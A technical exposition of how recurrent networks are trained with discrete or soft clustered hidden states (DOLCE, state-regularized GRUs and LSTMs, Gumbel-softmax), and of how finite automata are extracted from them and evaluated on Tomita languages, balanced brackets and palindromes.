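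The full version of DOLCE learns a separate prior and variance for each centroid. A centroid with a higher prior attracts hidden states from farther away. A wider Gaussian also reaches farther, but the factor $\sigma_i^{-H}$ lowers its peak, so a narrow Gaussian can have the higher value near its center even when a wide one surrounds it.

### How the soft state hardens

The variances start large, so early in training every centroid contributes to every soft state. They then shrink according to

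$$\sigma_i^2 = \frac{e^{a_i}}{\beta}, \qquad \beta \propto \frac{1}{E},$$

where $E$ is the squared error on the training strings. Gradient descent adjusts each $a_i$, which sets the width of one Gaussian relative to the others, while $\beta$ narrows all of them together as the error falls. Das and Mozer tried several schedules for $\beta$ and found that the choice made little difference.

An example with one hidden unit shows the effect. Let the two centroids be 0.2 and 0.8, with equal priors and variances, and suppose the network produces $h = 0.4$. The squared distances are 0.04 and 0.16, so the posterior probability of the nearer centroid is

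$$p(1 \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-0.12/2\sigma^2\big)}.$$

For simplicity, let the variance equal the training error. The last column gives the slope of $\hat h$ with respect to $h$, which multiplies the gradient during backpropagation through the clustering module.

| Training error | σ | Probability of 0.2 | Soft state | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.560 | 0.464 | 0.35 |
| 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.818 | 0.309 | 1.34 |
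| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.998 | 0.2015 | 0.09 |
| 0.0025 | 0.05 | almost 1 | 0.2000 | 0.000000005 |

At the largest variance, the soft state is close to the midpoint of 0.5, so the module blurs states that should be distinct. Hidden states of 0.2 and 0.8 would become 0.396 and 0.604. At $\sigma = 0.1$ the module nearly restores the true state, and at $\sigma = 0.05$ the soft state and the MAP estimate are practically the same.

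For a fixed $\beta$, the gradient is the true gradient of the function that the network computes, not a surrogate. With equal variances, differentiating the soft state gives

$$\frac{\partial \hat h}{\partial h} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p(i \mid h)\,(c_i - \hat h)(c_i - \hat h)^{\top}.$$

The sum measures how widely the posterior spreads over the centroids. Once nearly all the probability is on one centroid, $\hat h$ coincides with it and every term is close to zero. The output error can still adjust the output weights and the position of the last centroid the network visited, but almost no gradient reaches the recurrent weights, which is the same problem a threshold has.

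Tying $\beta$ to the error postpones this problem until the network has little left to learn. If an update raises the error, the Gaussians widen again, which can restore the gradient. A schedule that lowered the temperature after a fixed number of epochs would not widen them again, and could harden the states before the network had found a solution.

### Removing states the task does not need

The number of Gaussians, $K$, limits how many states the network can learn, and the right number is normally unknown. Das and Mozer choose a generous $K$ and add a penalty that encourages the network to use fewer states. If $K$ is too small, the training error does not reach zero, and they restart with a larger value.

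The penalty is the entropy of the priors, a measure of how evenly the probability spreads over the states. The total cost is

$$E - \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{K} q_i \ln q_i,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With eight equally likely states the entropy is $\ln 8 = 2.08$, with four it is 1.39, and with only one it is 0. The penalty alone would therefore push all the probability onto a single state. A state that the task needs survives because losing it would raise the classification error by more than the penalty saves.

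Gradient descent adjusts the priors, variances and centroids together with the network's weights to minimize the same total cost. Gaussian mixtures are usually fitted differently, by choosing the parameters that make the observed points most probable. The noise model motivates the formula for the soft state, but the cost does not require the Gaussians to match the actual scatter of the hidden states, or a prior $q_i$ to equal the share of time that the network spends in state $i$.

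A low prior does not remove a state completely. In the two-centroid example, suppose the centroid at 0.8 has a prior of 0.01 and the one at 0.2 has a prior of 0.99. The two posteriors are equal at

$$h = 0.5 + \frac{\sigma^2 \ln 99}{0.6}.$$

At $\sigma = 0.5$ this boundary is at 2.41, which a sigmoid unit cannot reach, so no hidden state is assigned to the centroid at 0.8. At $\sigma = 0.1$ the boundary is at 0.58, and any hidden state above it is assigned to that centroid. As the variance approaches zero, the influence of any fixed positive prior disappears, and Das and Mozer's priors are always positive because they compute each one as an exponential divided by a sum of exponentials. The reliable way to count a trained network's states is therefore to enumerate those it can reach, rather than to count the large priors.

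### Comparison on the Tomita languages

Das and Mozer tested five methods on all seven Tomita languages, using the same narrow version of the fifth language that Zeng and colleagues used. The methods used the same second-order architecture and differed only in how they clustered the hidden states.

| Method | Treatment of the hidden states |
|---|---|
| No clustering | left as real-valued vectors |
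| Rigid quantization | moved to fixed discrete values during training, as in the binary-unit method |
| Quantization after training | grouped by Forgy's algorithm once training has ended |
| DOLCE, unsupervised | grouped by Forgy's algorithm during training |
| DOLCE, supervised | replaced by the Gaussian-mixture soft state during training |

Forgy's algorithm (1965) finds both the number of clusters and the boundaries between them. Das and Mozer (1998), in *Dynamic Online Clustering and State Extraction*, call the two versions of DOLCE DOLCEu and DOLCEs. In the unsupervised version, DOLCEu, the classification error does not affect the choice of clusters. The network replaces each hidden state with a weighted average of that state and its cluster's centroid, and the current error determines the weights.

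Each language had a fixed training set of 50 to 150 strings, half of them members of the language. The longest training strings had 5 to 10 symbols, depending on the language. For every method and language, Das and Mozer trained ten networks from different random weights and tested them on 3,000 new strings, again half of them members.

Both versions of DOLCE made fewer errors than the three other methods, and the supervised version consistently beat the unsupervised one. Das and Mozer present the results as bar charts without exact error counts, and they do not rank the other three methods in the text. The charts' vertical scales, which run to 2,000 errors for one language and 800 for another, give only a rough idea of the range. For comparison, a network that gave the same answer to every string would make 1,500 errors.

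The most informative comparison is between unsupervised DOLCE and quantization after training. Both use Forgy's algorithm, and they differ mainly in whether they apply it while the weights are still changing. Clustering during training gave better results, which suggests that it changes the hidden states the network learns. If it had only found clusters that would have formed anyway, applying the algorithm after training should have worked about as well.

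The rigid networks cannot drift, so their errors on new strings must come from learning the wrong automaton. DOLCE's advantage over them therefore can't come from better stability on long strings. It may come from the entropy penalty, since a small training set is consistent with many automata and a preference for fewer states helps choose among them. The smoother training could also lead to better solutions. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it didn't test the Gaussian mixture without the penalty.

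### Restarts and tuning

For both DOLCE and the alternatives, Das and Mozer restarted any run that did not converge, and they do not report how many runs they replaced. The averages therefore cover only networks that learned their training sets, and do not measure how often each method converged.

The 1993 paper does not report how many runs failed with rigid quantization or with no clustering, which would have been direct evidence on whether discrete states make some automata harder to learn. It also does not compare training times. DOLCE adds $K(H+2)$ parameters to the network and computes $K$ distances at every step, but these additions are small for networks of the size that the Tomita languages need.

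The settings also varied by language. For DOLCE, the researchers chose the learning rate and $\lambda$ through quick experiments to make convergence on the training set more likely. They also tuned the learning parameters of the other methods for training performance. The tuning did not use the test strings, so it should not have inflated the scores directly. But a new language would require repeating the search, and DOLCE has one more setting to tune than a network without clustering.

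Das and Mozer's comparison of several ways to divide up the state space was unusual for its time. Jacobsson's 2006 review found no study that compared such methods for extraction, and Das and Mozer measured how well the networks classified strings instead. Their 1993 paper does not report the automata the networks learned or how many states survived the entropy penalty, so we can't tell how close the surviving states came to the smallest DFA.

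### Exactness at zero and nonzero error

At zero training error, $\beta$ is infinite and the variances are zero. The trained network then meets all three conditions for exact extraction.

- **Finitely many states.** Every soft state is exactly one of the $K$ centroids. The start vector may add one more state.
- **Nothing else passes between steps.** The next update reads $\hat h$ and discards $h$.
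- **One next state for each state and symbol.** The choice of centroid involves no random numbers, as long as a fixed rule settles ties.

With 20 centroids and two input symbols, the enumeration procedure needs at most 42 updates. Jacobsson therefore calls the conversion to a finite machine trivial when this kind of training succeeds.

Training normally stops before the error is exactly zero. A sigmoid output unit, for instance, can approach a target of 0 or 1 but never equal it. The variances are then small but positive, and the first condition fails because a soft state can take infinitely many values between the centroids. The other two conditions still hold. Replacing each soft state with its MAP estimate restores the first condition, but only for the hardened network.

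The soft and hardened networks may still agree on every string. In the two-centroid example with $\sigma = 0.1$ and sigmoid hidden units, any hidden state of 0.4 or less gives a soft state between 0.2 and 0.2015, and any hidden state of 0.6 or more gives one between 0.7985 and 0.8. Suppose the network starts in one of these intervals and, for each interval and input symbol, the soft states in the interval all lead to hidden states of 0.4 or less or all lead to hidden states of 0.6 or more. The next soft state then also falls in one of the intervals, so displacements cannot build up however long the string is. If, within each interval, the network also accepts at every soft state or rejects at every soft state, the two networks accept exactly the same strings.

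Verifying this with two intervals and two symbols takes four checks of the update and two of the output. Das and Mozer do not report such a test, and a low training error alone does not establish that the soft network and its DFA agree.

On some tasks, the states never harden fully. Das and Mozer also applied DOLCE to records of a software development process, where each symbol stood for an operation and the network had to predict the next one. The data were noisy, and Das and Mozer thought a small automaton was unlikely to describe them. In initial results, DOLCE's predictions were at least three times more accurate than those of a standard recurrent network. But if the error cannot approach zero, the rule for $\beta$ keeps the Gaussians wide, and any automaton obtained by hardening such a network could behave quite differently from it.

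## Learned centroids in a GRU trained on regular languages

By 2019, GRUs and LSTMs had replaced the second-order networks of the 1990s. Wang and Niepert gave these newer networks discrete states using state regularization, in which the network moves between $k$ learned centroids. The mechanism closely resembles DOLCE's Gaussian mixture, but Wang and Niepert name the binary networks of Zeng's group as the most similar earlier work and do not cite Das and Mozer. Carolin Lawrence joined them for the 2022 journal version, *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks to Extract Automata and Explain Predictions*.

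### The two-part cell

The first part of the cell is an ordinary recurrent update, which combines the previous hidden state and the current symbol into an intermediate vector:

$$u_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t).$$

An ordinary GRU would pass $u_t$ to the next step. The state-regularized GRU instead compares it with the centroids $s_1, \dots, s_k$ and gives each one a weight:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(u_t \cdot s_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} \exp(u_t \cdot s_j/\tau)}.$$

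The dot product $u_t \cdot s_i$ is the centroid's score, and $\tau$ is the temperature. The 2019 paper also allows the negative Euclidean distance as a score, but its experiments use the dot product.

There are two ways to get the next hidden state from these weights:

- **Sampling:** choose centroid $j$ with probability $\alpha_j$ and set $h_t = s_j$.
- **Averaging:** set $h_t = \sum_i \alpha_i s_i$, which is a soft state.

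Sampling gives a discrete state immediately, but ordinary backpropagation cannot pass through the random choice. Training would need a method such as reinforcement learning, which Wang and Niepert say is often less stable and less efficient, so they use averaging in their experiments.

The centroids start at random values between −0.5 and 0.5, and gradient descent trains them together with the rest of the network. In a GRU with 100 hidden units, 50 centroids add 5,000 parameters, compared with 30,000 weights in the three matrices that the GRU applies to its hidden state.

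The dot-product weights are a special case of DOLCE's posterior probabilities. Expanding the squared distance in the Gaussian formula shows that they equal the posteriors of a mixture in which every variance is $\tau$ and each prior is proportional to $\exp(\|s_i\|^2/2\tau)$. If two centroids are equally far from a hidden state, the one with the larger norm therefore gets more weight. The two methods differ more in training, where DOLCE narrows its Gaussians as the error falls and penalizes extra states, while state regularization keeps $\tau$ fixed and has no such penalty.

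The states can still harden during training when the temperature is fixed. The weights depend on the scores divided by $\tau$, so they become sharper if the network learns centroids whose scores are further apart. With 100 hidden units, a small difference in each coordinate is enough. If every coordinate of $u_t$ is 0.5 or −0.5, and each coordinate of the best centroid is 0.2 further than another centroid's in the direction of the matching coordinate's sign, the best centroid's score is higher by $100 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 = 10$.

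### The Gumbel-softmax variant

The journal version adds two more ways to choose the next state. One is the same softmax at a temperature close to zero. The other is the Gumbel-softmax, a differentiable approximation to sampling that Jang, Gu and Poole (2016) introduced in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*. Another group discovered it independently and called it the concrete distribution.

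The method starts from an exact way to choose option $i$ with probability $\pi_i$. This procedure draws a separate random number $r_i$ between 0 and 1 for each option, computes the noise term $g_i = -\ln(-\ln r_i)$, and chooses the option with the largest value of $\ln \pi_i + g_i$. It works because $-\ln r_i / \pi_i$ behaves like the random waiting time of a clock that rings at rate $\pi_i$. The clock that rings first has the largest value of $\ln \pi_i + g_i$, and since the rates sum to 1, clock $i$ rings first with probability $\pi_i$.

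Choosing the largest value is still a step function, so the Gumbel-softmax replaces that choice with a softmax. In the state-regularized cell the scores take the place of the log probabilities:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp\big((u_t \cdot s_i + g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j} \exp\big((u_t \cdot s_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}.$$

For example, suppose two centroids have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and the random draws are 0.3 and 0.8. The noise terms are then −0.19 and 1.50, and adding them to the log probabilities gives −0.54 and 0.30. The second centroid has the higher total even though it is less likely. Its weight is 0.70 at $\tau = 1$ and 0.9998 at $\tau = 0.1$.

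The randomness is now in $g_i$, which does not depend on the network's weights, so the gradient can pass through the scores. Jang and colleagues note that a low temperature $\tau$ makes each sample nearly discrete but the gradient very variable, so they start with a high temperature and lower it to a small value above zero. They also describe a straight-through version, which takes its gradient from the softmax.

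### Two theorems

Wang and Niepert prove two results about networks that carry only the hidden state from one step to the next, a class that includes GRUs but not LSTMs.

**With sampling, the network moves between states like a probabilistic automaton.** A probabilistic automaton has finitely many states, and each pair of state and input symbol determines a probability distribution over next states instead of a single next state. If two different strings bring the network to the same centroid $s_q$ and the same symbol comes next, the update receives the same hidden state and symbol, so it computes the same $u_t$. The centroids are fixed after training, so the weights $\alpha$ are also the same. The distribution therefore depends only on the current centroid and the symbol, as the definition requires.

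**As $\tau$ approaches zero, the network moves between states like a DFA.** This holds for both sampling and averaging. Let centroid $M$ have the highest score, and let $\varepsilon_i > 0$ be its lead over centroid $i$. Its weight is

$$\alpha_M = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{i \ne M} \exp(-\varepsilon_i/\tau)}.$$

Every exponential in the sum approaches 0 as $\tau \to 0$, so $\alpha_M$ approaches 1 and the other weights approach 0. In the limit, sampling always chooses $s_M$, and the average equals $s_M$. This choice depends only on the current centroid and the symbol, by the argument of the first proof.

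The second proof assumes that one centroid has a strictly higher score than the others. If two centroids tied for the top score, they would have equal weights at every temperature, and each weight would approach one half instead of 1. Such ties are unlikely with learned real-valued parameters.

A sampled GRU visits finitely many states, but it fails one of the three conditions for exact extraction because its next state is not unique. An averaged GRU has a unique next state but fails a different condition, since it can visit infinitely many mixtures. Both meet all three conditions in the limit of zero temperature. The theorem does not establish that a network trained at $\tau = 1$ is equivalent to the DFA obtained by running it at $\tau \to 0$.

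Each string begins with a start token, which takes the hardened network to one of its centroids, and finishes with an end token. For the end token, the network applies the GRU once more but skips the centroids, then passes the result to a classifier. In the hardened network this result depends only on the last centroid, so one additional update is enough to mark a centroid as accepting or rejecting.

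### Extraction by counting transitions

Wang and Niepert read the automaton from the network's behavior on a set of strings:

1. Feed the network the start token and record the centroid with the highest weight as the start state.
2. Run every string through the network. At each symbol, find the centroid with the highest weight and add one to the count for the transition from the previous centroid to this one.
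3. For each centroid and symbol, keep the most frequent transition and discard the others.

Whether the result is exact depends on which state the network carries into the next step. The paper says that the procedure moves the network to the most probable state. If this means that the next update starts from that centroid, each pair of centroid and symbol can lead to only one next centroid, so the counts never conflict and every recorded transition is one that the hardened network makes. If the next update starts from the averaged state instead, the same pair can lead to different centroids on different strings. Keeping only the most frequent transition would then discard some real behavior, as in clustering after training. The published pseudocode does not specify which state the network carries forward, and step 3 is needed only if it is the averaged state.

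Counting also misses any transition that the strings do not use. The enumeration procedure avoids this and takes less computation. With 50 centroids and two symbols, it needs at most 101 updates, including one for the start token, and 50 more to find the accepting states. By comparison, the training set for Tomita 4 alone contains 2,571 strings.

The journal version offers a second rule, which keeps the transition with the highest average weight instead of the highest count. Suppose a centroid leads to A 90 times, with an average top weight of 0.6, and to B 10 times, with an average of 0.9. The first rule keeps A and the second keeps B, so an automaton built with the second rule could follow the network's less common behavior.

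### Averaged states at temperature 1

The experiments on regular languages use averaged states at $\tau = 1$, so the second theorem does not apply to them directly. How close the networks come to a DFA depends on how far the best centroid leads its rivals. If it leads all $k - 1$ of them by the same amount $\varepsilon$, its weight at $\tau = 1$ is

$$\alpha_M = \frac{1}{1 + (k-1)e^{-\varepsilon}}.$$

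| Lead over every rival | Top weight with 10 centroids | Top weight with 50 centroids |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 0.992 | 0.957 |
| 10 | 0.9996 | 0.998 |

With 50 centroids, a lead of 5 leaves a quarter of the weight on the other 49. The hidden state is then a mixture of centroids, and its exact position can depend on the whole string. A lead of 10 reduces the weight on the other 49 to about 0.2%.

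The top weight also affects whether small differences between hidden states shrink or grow. Suppose two centroids at distance $D$ share all the weight, in proportions $\alpha$ and $1 - \alpha$. Moving $u_t$ slightly along the line between them moves the averaged state by $\alpha(1-\alpha)D^2/\tau$ times as much. Two random centroids with 100 coordinates between −0.5 and 0.5 have a squared distance of about 17. At $\tau = 1$, the centroid step would then multiply a displacement by 3.1 if the top weight is 0.75, and by 0.03 if it is 0.998. The GRU update also scales the displacement, and training changes the distances between centroids, but a top weight near 1 still does much more to prevent drift than a lower one.

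There is limited direct evidence of how close the trained GRUs came to selecting a single centroid. For networks with ten centroids trained on Tomita 1, Wang and Niepert plot the weight on each centroid as the network reads the string 10. At temperatures up to 1, one centroid gets nearly all the weight at each step. They write that this behavior is common on regular languages, but the only average top weight they report is 0.83, for an LSTM trained on brackets. They also do not test whether the averaged network and its extracted automaton agree on long strings.

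### Results on the Tomita languages

Wang and Niepert first trained an ordinary single-layer GRU with 100 units on each of the seven languages. If it reached 100% training accuracy within an hour, they also trained a state-regularized GRU with 50 centroids. The training strings had up to 22 symbols, and the validation strings up to 28.

| Language | Training strings | Of which members | States in the smallest DFA | Correct DFA extracted |
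|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 265 | 12 | 2 | yes |
| 2 | 257 | 6 | 3 | yes |
| 3 | 2,141 | 1,028 | 5 | yes |
| 4 | 2,571 | 1,335 | 4 | yes |
| 5 | 1,651 | 771 | 4 | no |
| 6 | 2,523 | 1,221 | 3 | no |
| 7 | 1,561 | 745 | 5 | yes |

For Tomita languages 1 to 4 and 7, the extracted DFA was correct and already minimal, with each network using only as many of its 50 centroids as the smallest DFA has states. The binary network of Zeng and colleagues used six states for language 4, which minimization reduced to four.

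These automata also provide some evidence about hardening. If the extraction moved the network to a centroid after every symbol, a correct DFA means that the hardened network classifies strings of every length correctly, so hardening did not reduce accuracy on these five languages. The accuracy of the averaged networks themselves is known only for strings of limited length.

It is unclear why the networks used so few centroids, since nothing in the training objective rewards a small number of states. Part of the answer may be in the gradient. If $g$ is the gradient of the error with respect to $h_t$, a single step contributes

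$$\alpha_i\Big(g + \frac{g \cdot (s_i - h_t)}{\tau}\,u_t\Big)$$

to the gradient for centroid $i$. The whole expression is proportional to $\alpha_i$, so a centroid with almost no weight barely moves, and one that falls behind early may never catch up. This would explain why unused centroids remain unused, but it does not explain why two centroids never shared the role of one automaton state.

Wang and Niepert report a negligible difference in convergence time between state-regularized and ordinary GRUs on the five languages. Across all their experiments, neither kind of network consistently converged faster.

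### The failure on languages 5 and 6

Neither kind of GRU reached 100% accuracy on languages 5 and 6. The state-regularized GRU reached 97.2% on the training strings and 96.8% on the validation strings, and the extraction did not produce the correct DFA. The extraction may still have been faithful to the network, since an automaton that matches the network also reproduces its mistakes.

*A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* attributes the difficulty of languages 5 and 6 to how similar their member and non-member strings are. In language 5, replacing any one symbol of an even-length string changes the parity of both counts, which always moves the string into or out of the language. In language 6, replacing one symbol changes the difference between the counts by 2, which always removes a member from the language. A network must therefore track every symbol correctly.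 In language 1, every member repeats a single symbol, so the rest of the string is irrelevant once the other symbol appears. The number of states doesn't explain the failure, since languages 5 and 6 need only four and three states, while languages 3 and 7 need five.

The meaning of 97.2% also depends on the make-up of the training sets. A network that rejected every string would score 97.7% on the training set for language 2, but only 53% and 52% on those for languages 5 and 6. The state-regularized GRU had therefore learned much about the two harder languages, but not enough to produce a correct automaton.

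Ordinary GRUs can learn these languages. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) trained GRUs with two layers and 100 hidden units on all seven. Six reached 100% accuracy on held-out strings, and the one for language 6 reached 99.94%. Their extraction method tests a proposed DFA against the network and uses any disagreement to improve the DFA. It recovered the correct automaton for every language in under two seconds each, although the networks had no discrete training. Wang and Niepert used data-generating code from Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav's project and suggest two-layer networks as future work. In a state-regularized network, each layer would have its own centroids, so two layers with 50 each would allow 2,500 combined states.

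The type of recurrent network may matter as much as the number of layers. *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* found that on the most complex Tomita languages, second-order networks and a related multiplicative design gave correct DFAs much more often than the other networks it tested, including GRUs. State regularization can in principle follow any recurrent update, but the experiments on regular languages used only GRUs.

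All the successes are on languages that an ordinary GRU had already mastered, so they show that state regularization can preserve success on easy languages but are little evidence of whether it makes difficult ones easier or harder. Wang and Niepert do not report separate accuracies for the ordinary GRU on languages 5 and 6, which would have allowed a rough comparison. They also do not say how many random initializations they tried, so the failure rate of discrete training is unknown here too.

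The state-regularized GRU was trained as a separate network, so its automaton describes that network and not the ordinary GRU. Both networks learned the same five languages, but the experiments do not compare how their hidden states represent those languages.

### Later work with a learned temperature

The journal version repeats the Tomita results unchanged. It tests its two new ways of choosing the next state only on film reviews and digit images, where both ways have higher error rates than averaging.

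The same three researchers added a regular-language experiment in a follow-up, *Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration with Finite-State Probabilistic RNNs* (Wang, Lawrence and Niepert, 2020). They combined the centroids with the Gumbel-softmax and learned the temperature by gradient descent. They tried both the weighted average and a discrete choice with a straight-through gradient, and the average worked better. The discrete choice is closer to an automaton because it keeps the network on its centroids throughout training, so the more automaton-like version was again less successful.

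They trained a GRU with ten centroids on Tomita 3. The temperature started at 1, rose early in training and later fell. The network used five centroids, which is the minimum for this language. Wang and colleagues extracted its automaton at two points:

| Training iterations | Temperature | Extracted DFA | Transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 2.98 | correct | some very uncertain |
| 250,000 | 1.61 | correct | almost deterministic |

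At the earlier point, one transition went to the correct next state only 53% of the time. The extraction still produced the right automaton because it keeps only the most likely next state. If the network sampled its states, it would have only a 15% chance of making this transition correctly every time on a string that used it three times. A correct extracted DFA is therefore weak evidence that the network itself behaves like a DFA. The same applies to the 2019 results, which rely on the same kind of rule.

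The later measurement also confirms that temperature alone does not determine how discrete a network is. The transitions were almost deterministic at a temperature of 1.61, above the fixed value of 1 in the earlier experiments. The Gumbel noise may have encouraged this, since it often changes which centroid scores highest when the scores are close, and training can reduce this effect by widening the gap.

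This method's extraction algorithm explicitly passes the chosen centroid to the next update, which removes the ambiguity in the 2019 description. It also reports the mean and variance of each transition's probability, so a user can see uncertain transitions that the DFA alone would not show.

Wang and colleagues also applied the method to probabilistic automata, the kind of machine in the first theorem. They generated 10,170 strings from one automaton and 20,460 from another, then trained a GRU with four centroids on each set. They assigned half the centroids to acceptance and half to rejection in advance. The extracted automata closely matched the originals. In another test on the second language, with six centroids, one state of the original automaton accepted with probability 0.30 after reading a 0, and the corresponding probability in the extracted automaton was 0.29.

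## Learned centroids in an LSTM: brackets, film reviews and images

Wang and Niepert also added centroids to LSTMs, which carry a cell state $c_t$ as well as a hidden state. The centroids constrain only the hidden state, so an automaton built from them omits part of the network's memory. Wang and Niepert deliberately left the cell state unconstrained. They suspected that recurrent networks do badly on long inputs because the networks memorize too much in the hidden state, and they wanted training to move that memory into the cell state. Their LSTM experiments therefore measure accuracy, not whether an extracted automaton is correct.

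### What the centroids leave out

At each step the LSTM computes a new cell state and an intermediate vector:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \hat c_t, \qquad u_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t).$$

The symbol $\odot$ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old cell state to keep, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new content $\hat c_t$ to add, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the result to pass to $u_t$. The gates and the new content depend on the input symbol and $h_{t-1}$. The centroid step then turns $u_t$ into $h_t$, as in the GRU, while $c_t$ goes to the next step unchanged.

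This violates the condition that nothing else passes between steps, and lowering the temperature to zero doesn't help, because it makes only $h_t$ discrete.

Balanced brackets show the consequence. The language consists of strings of letters and round brackets in which every bracket has a partner, so a recognizer has to count the open brackets. The regularized LSTMs mostly used two centroids, one for "accept" and one for "reject". If the cell state holds the count, the same centroid and symbol can lead to different centroids:

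| String so far | Centroid | Open brackets | Centroid after one more ")" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ( | reject | 1 | accept |
| (( | reject | 2 | reject |
| ((( | reject | 3 | reject |

An extraction rule that keeps only one next state gets this wrong whichever state it keeps. If ")" always leads from "reject" to "reject", the automaton accepts only strings without brackets. If it always leads to "accept", the automaton accepts "(()", which has an unmatched bracket.

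A faithful description of the network would have to include the cell state. If one coordinate held an exact count and the others had no effect, the network would be equivalent to a finite automaton with a counter. Wang and Niepert draw a pushdown automaton for this language to show what they want the LSTM to imitate, but they do not extract one from a trained network.

### Peephole connections

A pushdown automaton consults the top of its stack before each move. To give the LSTM similar access to its memory, Wang and Niepert added peephole connections, which let the gates read the cell state. The forget gate becomes

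$$f_t = \sigma\big(W x_t + R h_{t-1} + p \odot c_{t-1} + b\big),$$

where $p$ is a vector of learned weights, so each gate reads only its own coordinate of the cell state. The input gate has the same form, and the output gate reads the new cell state $c_t$. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) credits peepholes to Felix Gers and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who found in 2000 that they helped networks measure precise intervals between events.

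Peepholes should matter more once a network has centroids. In an ordinary LSTM, $h_{t-1}$ is a squashed and gated copy of the cell state, so the gates already receive some information about the cell state. Centroids remove much of this information, and peepholes restore it.

### Balanced brackets

The networks had 100 hidden units and, where they used centroids, five of them. The large training set held 22,286 strings with brackets nested up to five deep, and the small one held 1,008. Training stopped according to the error on validation strings with depths of 6 to 10, so the results at those depths aren't entirely independent of training. The conference version of the paper gives these error rates on 1,000 test strings for networks trained on the large set:

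| Depth | Maximum length | LSTM | With peepholes | With centroids | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 100 | 0.5% | 2.2% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| 10–20 | 100 | 33.4% | 30.8% | 25.5% | 0.1% |
| 10–20 | 200 | 34.1% | 31.3% | 35.1% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 200 | 0.2% | 4.4% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 200 | 20.7% | 22.7% | 25.4% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 1,000 | 54.3% | 54.0% | 49.6% | 2.0% |

Only the LSTM with both centroids and peepholes generalizes well. On the hardest test, it makes about 20 errors in 1,000 strings, while the other three networks are wrong about half the time. It is still not an exact counter, which would make no errors at any depth. It also needs plenty of data. After training on the small set, it had an error of 38.0% on the hardest test, compared with 51.9% for the plain LSTM.

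The versions of the paper disagree about some of these figures. The preprint and the journal version, *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks to Extract Automata and Explain Predictions*, omit the LSTM with peepholes alone. For the LSTM with centroids alone, they give 54.0% on the hardest test, while the conference version gives 49.6%. In four of the six rows for the large dataset, their figure for centroids alone matches the conference version's figure for peepholes alone, which suggests that someone copied values from the wrong column. All versions agree on the plain LSTM and on the combination, but the bracket results are weak evidence about what centroids or peepholes contribute separately.

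The number of centroids also made a large difference in some tests on the small dataset, although Wang and Niepert call the combined network robust to this choice. At depth 10, for example, the error was 3.8% with two centroids and 13.8% with five. Two centroids gave the lowest error on three of the six tests and were close to the best on the others.

### Palindromes

The palindrome experiment includes all four networks, and the preprint and the journal version report the same figures. The language contains every string made of a sequence of letters followed by its reversal, such as "abba". Wang and Niepert trained the networks on about 230,000 strings of up to 25 letters, half of them palindromes, and tested them on strings of up to 500 letters.

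| Maximum length | LSTM | With peepholes | With centroids | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 31.2% | 28.4% | 28.0% | 10.5% |
| 200 | 42.0% | 36.2% | 36.0% | 16.7% |
| 500 | 47.7% | 41.5% | 44.6% | 29.8% |

At length 100, peepholes alone lower the error by 2.8 points and centroids alone by 3.2, but together they lower it by 20.7. Most of the combined improvement therefore comes from the interaction between the two changes. At length 500, the reductions are 6.2, 3.1 and 17.9 points, and the interaction accounts for about half of the combined improvement.

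The motivation for the design was to imitate a deterministic pushdown automaton, but no such automaton can recognize this language, because it reads from left to right and cannot detect the middle of the string. Whatever the network learned works differently, and its error rises quickly with string length.

Ofner and Kern (2021), in *State-Space Constraints Improve the Generalization of the Differentiable Neural Computer*, found a similar interaction. They constrained the cell state of an LSTM that controls a separate memory, either by squashing the state's values or by rewarding the network for returning to similar states. They trained the system to sort 5 to 15 numbers. Median accuracy stayed above 95% for up to 23 numbers with an ordinary LSTM, and for up to 48 with both constraints and a peephole design. Peepholes alone gave no improvement, and the constraints worked much less well without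 them.

Both designs improve generalization, but the explanations differ. In Ofner and Kern's design, the gates read the cell state instead of the hidden state, which stops information from bypassing the constrained vector. In the state-regularized LSTM, peepholes read the unconstrained vector and so give it more influence. Only Ofner and Kern's design restricts everything that the network carries forward, and neither design makes that memory discrete.

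### Where the network keeps its count

To see where LSTMs store memory, Wang and Niepert trained two ten-unit networks on brackets, a plain LSTM and one with centroids and peepholes. They plotted the hidden and cell states as each network read the same string. In the plain LSTM, they found the number of open brackets mainly in the hidden state and less in the cell state, and both vectors drifted. In the LSTM with centroids, the hidden state switched between two values, for "accept" and "reject", while one coordinate of the cell state rose and fell with the number of open brackets, and they saw no drift.

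A second set of plots, for networks with 100 units, includes an LSTM with centroids but no peepholes. Its hidden state also moved between a few values, so the simpler hidden state does not depend on peepholes.

A two-layer LSTM with centroids and peepholes classified film reviews more accurately from its last cell state than from its last hidden state. The cell state therefore held relevant information that the centroids did not.

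These results support the claim that the regularized network counts in its cell state, but the evidence for a contrast with the plain LSTM is weaker. The ten-unit plot shows only one network of each kind, on a string with brackets only three deep, well within the training range. The two networks also differ in both centroids and peepholes.

The cell state and hidden state are also hard to separate in a plain LSTM. Because $h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$, a count in the cell state is usually visible in the hidden state too. If the cell counts in steps of 1, for example, $\tanh(c_t)$ is 0.76 at a count of 1, 0.96 at 2, 0.995 at 3 and 0.999 at 4, so larger counts are barely distinguishable in the hidden state.

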